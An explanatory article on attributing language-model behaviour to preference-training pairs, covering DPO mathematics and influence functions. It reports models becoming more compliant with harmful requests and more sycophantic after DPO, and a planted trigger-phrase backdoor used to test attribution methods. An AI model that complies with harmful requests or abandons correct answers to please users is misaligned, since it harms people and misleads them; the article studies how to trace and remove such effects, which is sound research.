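# Which Preference Examples Change a Model's Alignment Behavior

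## How a preference pair changes a model

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between responses. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model judges which response is better, and that response is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs to make models more helpful, more truthful or less willing to do harm, but the trained model sometimes picks up behavior that nobody intended. Finding the pairs that caused such behavior is a problem in training data attribution, the study of which training examples made a model act as it does.

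In pair 96916 of the preference data for OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the nonprofit institute Ai2, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The chosen response is the poem. The rejected response declines, saying that mocking anyone's appearance is disrespectful. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study from Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting neural networks, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 just before and just after preference training. The later model complied with certain harmful requests that the earlier one had refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

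The poem pair may have helped cause that, but it is one of about 378,000 pairs, and some of the others point the opposite way. In one, the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show and the rejected response writes it. Reading the pairs isn't enough to tell whether the poem pair contributed, because that depends on how training on a pair changes a model's parameters.

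### From comparisons to scores

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. After pretraining on a large body of text, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, where each training step raises the log-probability of an example response. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only good responses to copy, and preference training adds bad ones for comparison.

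Preference training improved OLMo 2 7B substantially. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the models' technical report, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 51.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 55.9 after preference training. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a comparison model, rose from 10.2% to 27.9%. The safety score fell only slightly, from 94.6 to 93.7, so few people would have looked for the change that Goodfire found.

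To train on comparisons, one needs a mathematical account of how a choice between two responses comes about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring the first response depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

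Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained scoring models on crowdworkers' choices and checked the predicted percentages against held-out choices. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. These results suggest that the formula fits real judges' choices on average, for the kind of data the models were trained on.

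The Bradley-Terry model can still fail for particular sets of responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores exist only if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around any three responses (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Cyclic preferences break this condition, but preferences that rank the responses in a clear order can break it too. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they must then prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, no scores fit, however large the model is.

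The older way to use the formula is to train a reward model. Developers take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A reinforcement learning stage follows. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. In this arrangement a pair reaches the language model only indirectly, by shifting the scores that the reward model gives to other text. Anyone tracing a behavior back to a pair has two training runs to get through.

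### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model, so that each pair acts on the language model's own parameters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage: maximize expected reward, minus a constant $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and the divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved from it. For any reward function $r$, the best possible model has a known form:

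$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In words, multiply the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_r(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

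Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, in terms of the language model alone. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since DPO began:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

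Fitting the formula to the data then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big].$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call $m$ the implicit reward margin in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. It is $\beta$ times how much more DPO has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. A larger margin means a lower loss.

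The scale of a margin depends on the version of the loss, so a threshold such as "margin below 0.5" is meaningless unless that version is specified. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, so a margin of 2 means that the gap in log-probability between the two responses has widened by 20. This change is summed over every token in both responses, so for two 300-token responses it averages about 0.03 per token. *Olmo 3* (2025), on Ai2's next model family, sets $\beta$ to 5 and divides each response's change in log-probability by its length. With the same two 300-token responses, a widening of 20 would then give a margin of only 0.33.

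### What one pair contributes to a training step

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, and therefore along the bracketed term, which points toward a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the margin falls. (The last line of the appendix derivation in Rafailov et al. reverses the sign inside $\sigma$, but the main text has it right.)

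Three invented pairs show the size of the effect, with $\beta = 0.1$ and changes in log-probability counted from the reference model.

| Pair | Change for chosen | Change for rejected | Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| B | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | −12 | +8 | −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

Pair C gets more than seven times the weight of pair A. The model has already moved toward the label on pair A, so further training on that pair does little. On pair C it has moved the wrong way, so DPO makes a large correction. Reducing the weight as the model moves toward the label seems to matter for stability. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight, which simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, can make the model degenerate. The model they trained this way answered summarization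 prompts by repeating the word "when" over and over.

A low margin can have more than one cause. Pair C may be hard, meaning that the chosen response is better but the model hasn't yet learned why. Or its labels may have been swapped. Swapping the labels on pair A would change its margin to −2 and its weight to 0.88, the same as pair C's, so the formula can't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabeled one. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace et al., 2024) makes this point about mislabeled pairs and adds that ambiguous pairs, on which careful judges would disagree, are also likely to produce strong updates once the model has overfitted.

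Such pairs are probably common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, so the disagreement rate doesn't directly measure how many labels are wrong.

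At the start of DPO, the model in training is an exact copy of the reference model, so every margin is 0, every weight is 0.5 and every loss is 0.69. The margin therefore carries no information about difficulty at that point, and any difficulty score (a number that ranks pairs by how hard they are to learn) needed before training must be based on something else. Margins differ only as training proceeds. In a run with a single pass over the data, like those in *Olmo 3*, a pair's margin when it comes up reflects what the model has learned from earlier pairs. The same pair might get a weight of 0.5 if it came first and 0.12 if it came last. Once the model has trained on the pair itself, the margin also reflects memorization. Zhang and colleagues, who interpret the margin as "model-perceived difficulty", analyzed it at checkpoints from the end of full passes of DPO.

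The two terms in the bracket push the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, but both act on the same parameters. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, a small step along $g_w - g_l$ widens the gap between the log-probabilities, but the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to $|g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$. This is negative when the gradients overlap strongly and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Both responses can then lose probability to other responses while the margin rises, a possibility that Wills and colleagues also note.

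*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows experimentally that when the two responses in a pair are similar, DPO can shift probability from the chosen response to responses with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can therefore make it less safe. Filtering out the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this damage. Because a correctly labeled refusal pair can promote compliance, sorting pairs by what their labels seem to teach will misclassify such pairs.

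Some evidence suggests that the push away from the rejected response affects a model more than the pull toward the chosen one. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on four sets of mathematics pairs, covering every combination of right and wrong answers. The model scored 57.26% and 57.09% when the rejected answers were wrong, and 56.72% and 56.63% when they were right. These gaps are too small to be strong evidence. Surprisingly, training on pairs that chose a wrong answer over a right one gave a score only 0.63 points lower than training on pairs that did the reverse.

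A pair's effect on behavior depends on its weight and on the length and direction of the bracketed term. The weight and length together affect how far the parameters move at one step, and the direction affects whether that move changes a given behavior. A pair about French grammar could keep a weight of 0.88 throughout training and leave the rate of harmful responses unchanged. An influence score, which estimates how one training example changes a measured behavior, has to take the direction into account, but a difficulty score built from the margin alone leaves it out. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the two scores will agree, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

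### The datasets behind most of the experiments

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected the Anthropic-HH dataset. Crowdworkers talked with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses. When they were trying to provoke bad behavior, they instead picked the more harmful response, which counts as the worse of the pair. The first batch has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later batches add about 76,000, nearly all on helpfulness. The researchers left out comparisons with the weakest stated preference, which should have removed some ambiguous pairs. Even so, they and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

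In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the crowdworkers with OpenAI's GPT-4. They collected 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 pairs.

The OLMo 2 developers scaled up that recipe, using 366,700 prompts for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B. (Goodfire's set of 378,000 matches the larger figure.) They collected responses from 20 models, and GPT-4o rated them on the same four aspects. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the rejected one was sampled from the rest, so the gap in quality varies considerably between pairs. None of the four aspects is harmlessness, which may explain why a mocking poem was rated above a polite refusal. The label on pair 96916 could even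 be right by the standard GPT-4o applied.

The Olmo 3 developers used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs, depending on the model. Goodfire later found the same kind of side effect in Dolci, the Olmo preference set of about 260,000 pairs. DPO on Dolci improves a model's general performance but weakens its resistance to certain harmful requests. Researchers often use the Olmo sets because Ai2 publishes the chosen and rejected responses, so outsiders can find a suspect pair, change it and train again.

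## Defining an example's effect before measuring it

Suppose someone suspects that the poem pair made OLMo 2 more willing to comply with harmful requests. The obvious test is to delete the pair, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changes. They could also swap the pair's labels, give it extra weight, or take one more training step on it. After any of these changes, they could count harmful responses or measure the loss on held-out preferences. These tests can rank the same pairs in different orders, even when each is run correctly.

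So "the effect of this pair" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the behavior measure, the change made to the data, and the training that follows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call these three choices a specification. Write $B(\theta)$ for the behavior measure of a model with parameters $\theta$, $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ for the model trained on the original data, and $\theta_k$ for the model that results from changing pair $k$. The effect of the change is

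$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(\theta_k) - B(\theta_{\mathcal D})\big],$$

where the expectation averages over randomness in training and evaluation. An influence score is positive when the pair raises the measure, so for a removal the sign has to be reversed. If deleting a pair lowers the harmful response rate by 0.1 points, the pair's influence is +0.1.

### Removing one pair at a time

The best-known way to define an example's effect is leave-one-out retraining. This means deleting the example, training again from the same starting point with the same settings, and comparing the result with the model trained on the full dataset. The difference is easy to interpret, but measuring it for every pair in a preference dataset is impractical because each pair needs its own training run.

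In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 258,622 pairs from Dolci. Their 15 runs took 1,578 hours on H100 GPUs, about 105 hours each. Doing one such run for each pair would take 27 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the price assumed in *Olmo 3*, this would cost about $54 million, roughly 20 times the $2.75 million that the same report gives for developing its 32-billion-parameter model. UltraFeedback is smaller and its runs are shorter, but 60,000 runs on it would still cost over $2 million.

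Even that budget allows only one run per pair. Two runs on identical data differ somewhat because of random factors such as the order of the examples, and the effect of one pair among 258,622 will usually be smaller than that difference. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, that averaged over 50 random seeds. Measuring 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. Repeating each run 50 times on Dolci would cost about $2.7 billion.

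Researchers therefore estimate influence with formulas and use retraining only to check the estimates. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which researchers retrain on many random subsets of the data and see how well the estimated scores predict the results. Averaging over seeds isn't always the right goal, because a preference pair might leave the average harmful response rate unchanged and still make an occasional run much worse. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work on how data affects the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs.

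### How far the rankings can diverge

Methods for estimating influence often disagree, usually because some are thought to be inaccurate. Li and colleagues studied how much disagreement would remain without any inaccuracy, using a problem small enough to compute the answers almost exactly. They trained a logistic regression model to sort FashionMNIST's small clothing images by category. With the regularization they used, the training loss has a single lowest point, so retraining to convergence always gives the same model. In each run, they trained on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 of them by their influence on each of 1,000 test images. They repeated some comparisons on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs.

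The table gives the agreement between rankings as Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Loss and margin over the best rival class | 0.747 | 0.944 |
| Behavior measure | Loss and raw score of the correct class | 0.408 | 0.501 |
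| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training that follows | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training that follows | One step and inverse-Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

The raw score of the correct class is an unreliable substitute for the loss because it ignores the other classes. A training image can raise the correct class's score and raise a rival's score even more, which increases the loss.

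On the logistic regression, the rankings differed most depending on whether they accounted for the training that follows. The one-step ranking measures what happens after a single update on the example. The inverse-Hessian ranking estimates where training would settle if the example had slightly more weight and the model could readjust to all its data. (The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction.) That readjustment mostly undoes changes that would sharply raise the loss on other examples. With $\tau = 0.043$, the two rankings put any two training images in the same order about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They overlapped more at the top, where 38% of the images in the top 5% of one ranking were also in the top 5% of the other, compared with 5% by chance. Even so, someone who inspected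 only the top of one ranking would miss most of the images at the top of the other.

In this comparison, the researchers added to the Hessian a damping constant 100 times as large as the model's regularization constant, so the readjustment isn't quite exact. But heavy damping makes an inverse-Hessian ranking more like a one-step ranking, so it probably didn't cause the difference between the two.

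The results for removal and extra weight are harder to generalize. On the logistic regression, the two nearly agree when the extra weight is tiny ($\tau = 0.980$ at 0.00001) and agree less as it grows. On the network, they are unrelated at both weights. One possible reason is that the network's training stopped after a fixed number of passes through the data rather than at a minimum of its loss, so further training would change the network regardless of what was done to the example.

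The experiments show that when two influence methods disagree about a language model, the disagreement alone isn't evidence that either is inaccurate. They can't show how large the disagreement will be, because neither of the models tested generates text or learns from preference pairs.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on a language model, though with supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, including 500 planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when the prompt contained a particular combination of phrases. The model then gave the planted answer to 81% of such prompts. They used TracIn, a gradient-based method, to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on a measure of this behavior, then retrained without the top 500. When the measure was the raw score of the planted answer, the rate fell to 5%, as low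 as when they removed exactly the 500 planted examples. When it was the loss on the entire response, the rate fell only to 56% on average and varied widely between seeds. When it was the loss on the explanation alone, the rate was still 80%.

The test prompts also mattered. When they lacked the trigger phrase, ranking quality fell from 0.87 to 0.31, even though the planted answer was still the target. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1. This matters for the OLMo 2 case, where some harmful requests succeeded only with a formatting instruction attached. An influence analysis that used harmful requests without that instruction could easily miss the responsible pairs.

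### Which behavior to measure

People who study preference data mostly measure a win rate, a validation loss, or how often a model shows a specific behavior, such as complying with harmful requests. The validation loss is the average DPO loss on preference pairs held out of training.

Validation loss is convenient because it is differentiable, as gradient-based influence formulas require. A win rate has no usable gradient because it depends on generated text and a judge's verdict. But a lower validation loss doesn't reliably mean a better model. Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and measured the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. The runs' ranking by loss had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking on chat benchmarks, and 0.10 with their ranking on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. At the smallest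 size, the run with the lowest loss did worst on the chat benchmarks. Changing $\beta$ changes the scale of the loss, which explains part of this, but the agreement between loss and benchmark rankings was still erratic among runs with the same $\beta$.

These experiments compared training settings, with one run per setting, so they don't prove that validation loss ranks individual pairs badly. But they are reason enough for anyone using validation loss in place of a win rate to show first that the two are correlated.

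Win rates can also mislead, because the judge may like things the developer doesn't want. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for features of responses that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even after adjusting for length. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and the winning response often contained unsafe content.

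If a pair from that data has a chosen response that complies with a dangerous request and a rejected one that declines, training on it would plausibly raise both the win rate with similar voters and the harmful response rate. Its influence on both measures is positive, even though a higher harmful response rate is a worse result. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic-HH had the opposite preference. In their data, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, so the same two responses could have opposite labels in the two datasets.

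To test the effect of such pairs, Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that showed the pattern most strongly and trained a reward model on the modified data. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its accuracy on everything else stayed within the margin of error. They didn't train a chat model with it, so the effect on actual responses is a reasonable inference.

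A behavior needs a precise definition before anyone can count it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 challenges of varying force. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Adding six challenges that named a particular wrong answer raised the rate for every model but left their ranking mostly unchanged. The 32% figure therefore depends on the wording of the challenges, and it doesn't cover other forms of sycophancy such as flattery.

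### Removing a pair or flipping its label

The DPO gradient shows why the change to the data matters. A pair with margin $m$ pushes on the parameters with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and removing the pair takes that push away. Flipping the label also adds a push in the opposite direction, with strength $\beta\,\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(-m) + \sigma(m) = 1$, the total change from flipping is always $\beta$, whatever the margin. For the three invented pairs from before:

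| Pair | Margin | Change in push from removing | Change in push from flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.12β | β |
| B | 0 | 0.50β | β |
| C | −2 | 0.88β | β |

Removing pair A changes the step very little, but flipping it changes the step more than eight times as much. For pair C, the two changes are almost the same size. At least for a single step, then, a difficulty score based on the margin helps predict the effect of removing a pair but not the effect of flipping it. Over a full training run, the calculation is more complicated because an early change alters the margins of all later pairs.

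In about half of the Olmo 3 pairs in the sycophancy study, a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a tiny one wrote the rejected response. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on them with every label reversed produced 0.6%. Yet when Blank and colleagues used a ranking method to remove up to 60,000 suspect pairs from the full dataset, the rate barely changed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the reversal affected every pair in its set and the removal affected less than a quarter of the full dataset. But they also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the large-against-tiny set were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy.

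With that much redundancy, the leave-one-out influence of any single pair is presumably close to zero, even though the pairs together raised the rate by 20 points. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that an estimate of the effect of removing data doesn't justify conclusions about reweighting or replacing it, and that the summed scores of many documents may not equal their effect as a group. The paper is about pretraining, but both points also apply to preference pairs.

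They also observe that data which helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it. In DPO, this makes continued training a poor measure of a pair's earlier effect. Pair A might have had a large effect early on but show little when someone takes one extra step on the finished model, because its weight has dropped. Full retraining includes the early effect. Continued training measures what more of the same data would do now, which is sometimes more useful.

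### What to write down first

Before computing any scores, a practitioner should write down the specification in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the OLMo 2 case it might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Share of 500 harmful requests, each with a word limit, that the model fulfills according to a named judge |
| Stand-in used for scoring | Log-probability of a complying response minus that of a refusal, on the same 500 requests |
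| Change to the data | Swap the labels of the 1,000 top-ranked pairs |
| Training that follows | Full DPO from the same fine-tuned model, with the same β and learning rate |
| Repetition | Five random seeds for the original data and the same five for the changed data |
| Side effects to watch | Win rate, and refusals of harmless requests |

The stand-in has its own row because a gradient-based method can't use the judge's verdicts directly. Before running the scoring, it's worth checking on a few existing checkpoints that the stand-in rises when the harmful response rate does.

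## Scoring pairs with gradients

Deleting the poem pair and retraining OLMo 2 would take a whole training run, and the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. Gradient methods start from the finished model and calculate how its parameters would change if the pair had slightly more weight in training. Most build on the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find observations that distort a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

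### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training minimizes the average loss over $N$ examples,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i,\theta),$$

and has reached the minimum $\hat\theta$, where the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. Now give example $k$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z_k,\theta)$. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta + \delta$, and the gradient of the new objective is zero there:

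$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\delta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_k,\hat\theta+\delta) = 0.$$

For a small $\delta$, the first term is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. In the second term one can evaluate the gradient at $\hat\theta$, since the error is a product of two small quantities. That leaves $H\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, so

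$$\delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_k,\hat\theta).$$

This is the shift in the parameters. The behavior measure $B$ changes by approximately $\nabla B^\top\delta$, and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence score:

$$I_k = -\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k,\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the measure. Deleting the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted effect of deletion is $-I_k/N$.

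Without $H^{-1}$, the score would only compare the gradient direction that raises $B$ with the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The Hessian adds what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. The same push shifts the minimum only slightly in a direction where the training loss curves steeply, but much further in a flat one, just as a spring's displacement is the force divided by its stiffness.

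Koh and Liang illustrated the difference with logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7. This was an artifact of pixel values never being negative, which means the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. On a ten-digit version of the task, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified test image and retrained without each in turn. The predictions closely matched the actual changes in loss.

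### Where the derivation breaks down

Unlike regularized logistic regression, language models don't have a single minimum that training can reach. They have so many parameters that many settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, often after one pass over the data in DPO, and the loss can curve downward in some directions there. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice.

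The usual fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the Hessian one would get if the model's outputs were linear in its parameters. It has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in those outputs. The damping constant $\lambda$ adds the same small curvature in every direction, which guarantees that $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse.

For DPO this requires some care about what counts as an output. The loss isn't generally convex in the model's raw token scores, because the rejected response's log-probability enters with a minus sign. It is convex in the margin $m$, and if one treats the margin as the output, the matrix becomes

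$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i \nabla m_i^\top.$$

Preference losses are convex in the margin but not in a neural network's parameters, so the original derivation of influence approximations doesn't apply, although *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that the losses' convexity makes these approximations theoretically sound for preference training.

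Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence scores for neural networks match leave-one-out retraining so badly. They divided the gap into five parts and measured each on tasks that included image classification and language modeling. Three parts accounted for most of it:

- Leave-one-out retraining starts from the beginning, while the formula describes a shift from the finished model's parameters.
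- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
- If the original run stopped early, training again without the example also moves the parameters for reasons unrelated to the example.

The errors from the linear approximation and from inexact inversion were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens if someone adjusts the finished model to do slightly better or worse on one example while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to their original values.

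So a score for the poem pair estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished OLMo 2, which could differ from the effect of rerunning DPO without the pair. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues expect such scores to miss large reorganizations of a model during training. This may matter less in DPO than in pretraining because DPO keeps a model fairly close to its reference model, but that is a guess.

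### The formula for a DPO pair

The gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Substituting it into the influence function cancels the minus signs:

$$I = \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\,(g_w - g_l)}_{\text{agreement}}.$$

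The weight is always positive, so the sign of the score depends only on the agreement. The score is positive when moving from the rejected response toward the chosen one raises the behavior measure.

The weight alone doesn't determine the size of the score either. The invented pairs A and C had weights of 0.12 and 0.88 (times $\beta$). If their agreements were 1.0 and 0.1, pair A would have the larger influence, 0.12 against 0.088 (again times $\beta$), although pair C is much harder for the model.

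The most common choice of $B$ is the loss on a set of validation pairs. Its gradient is minus the validation direction,

$$d_{\text{val}} = \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_j)\,\big(g_w^{(j)} - g_l^{(j)}\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix and scored each pair as $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle d_{\text{val}},\, g_w - g_l\rangle$. Their sign is reversed, so a high score means the pair lowers the validation loss. They later trained models on pairs with low, medium and high scores. The validation pairs also have weights, and those with the lowest margins have the largest weights. A mislabeled validation pair often has a low margin, in which case it affects the direction $d_{\text{val}}$ more than a correct pair that the model has already learned.

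For the OLMo 2 case, a better $B$ would be the stand-in suggested earlier, the log-probability of complying with a harmful request minus that of refusing. Its gradient is easy to compute. A gradient can also come from a judge's scores. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) computed one with a technique from reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses to each test question, had a judge score them, and weighted each response's log-probability gradient by its score minus the question's average. The combined gradient points toward the responses the judge scored above average and away from the others. The same approach should work for a win rate, though sampling would add some noise.

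The formula can also cover label flips. Koh and Liang show that the effect of replacing one example with another is the difference between their influences, even for a discrete change such as a new label. As in a single training step, the margin drops out, and the predicted effect of a flip is $-\beta/N$ times the agreement. Pairs can therefore be ranked for flipping by agreement alone, but ranking them for deletion also requires the weight.

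### Leaving out the curvature

Inverting a Hessian with billions of rows is impossible, and the simplest alternative is to drop it. The score is then the dot product between $\nabla B$ and the direction in which training on the pair moves the parameters. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions, which is unlikely for a neural network. The dot product is easier to defend as an estimate of the effect of taking one more gradient descent step on the pair. It leaves out how the parameters readjust to the rest of the data, and in the FashionMNIST experiment that omission was enough to make the two rankings nearly unrelated.

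Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. This prevents a few pairs with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also discards information about how large an update each pair produces. In DPO, the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, multiplies the whole gradient and so cancels out of the cosine. Two analysts studying the same pairs could therefore disagree about whether difficulty predicts influence because one used dot products, which include this weight, and the other used cosines.

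An example with two parameters shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the behavior measure rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and three pairs move the parameters along P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (−1, 0.2). The Hessian of the training loss is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second.

| Score | P | Q | R | Order |
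|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.68 | P, Q, R |
| With the Hessian | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.08 | Q, P, R |
| Dot product, Q five times as long | 0.80 | 3.00 | −0.68 | Q, P, R |
| Cosine, Q five times as long | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.67 | P, Q, R |

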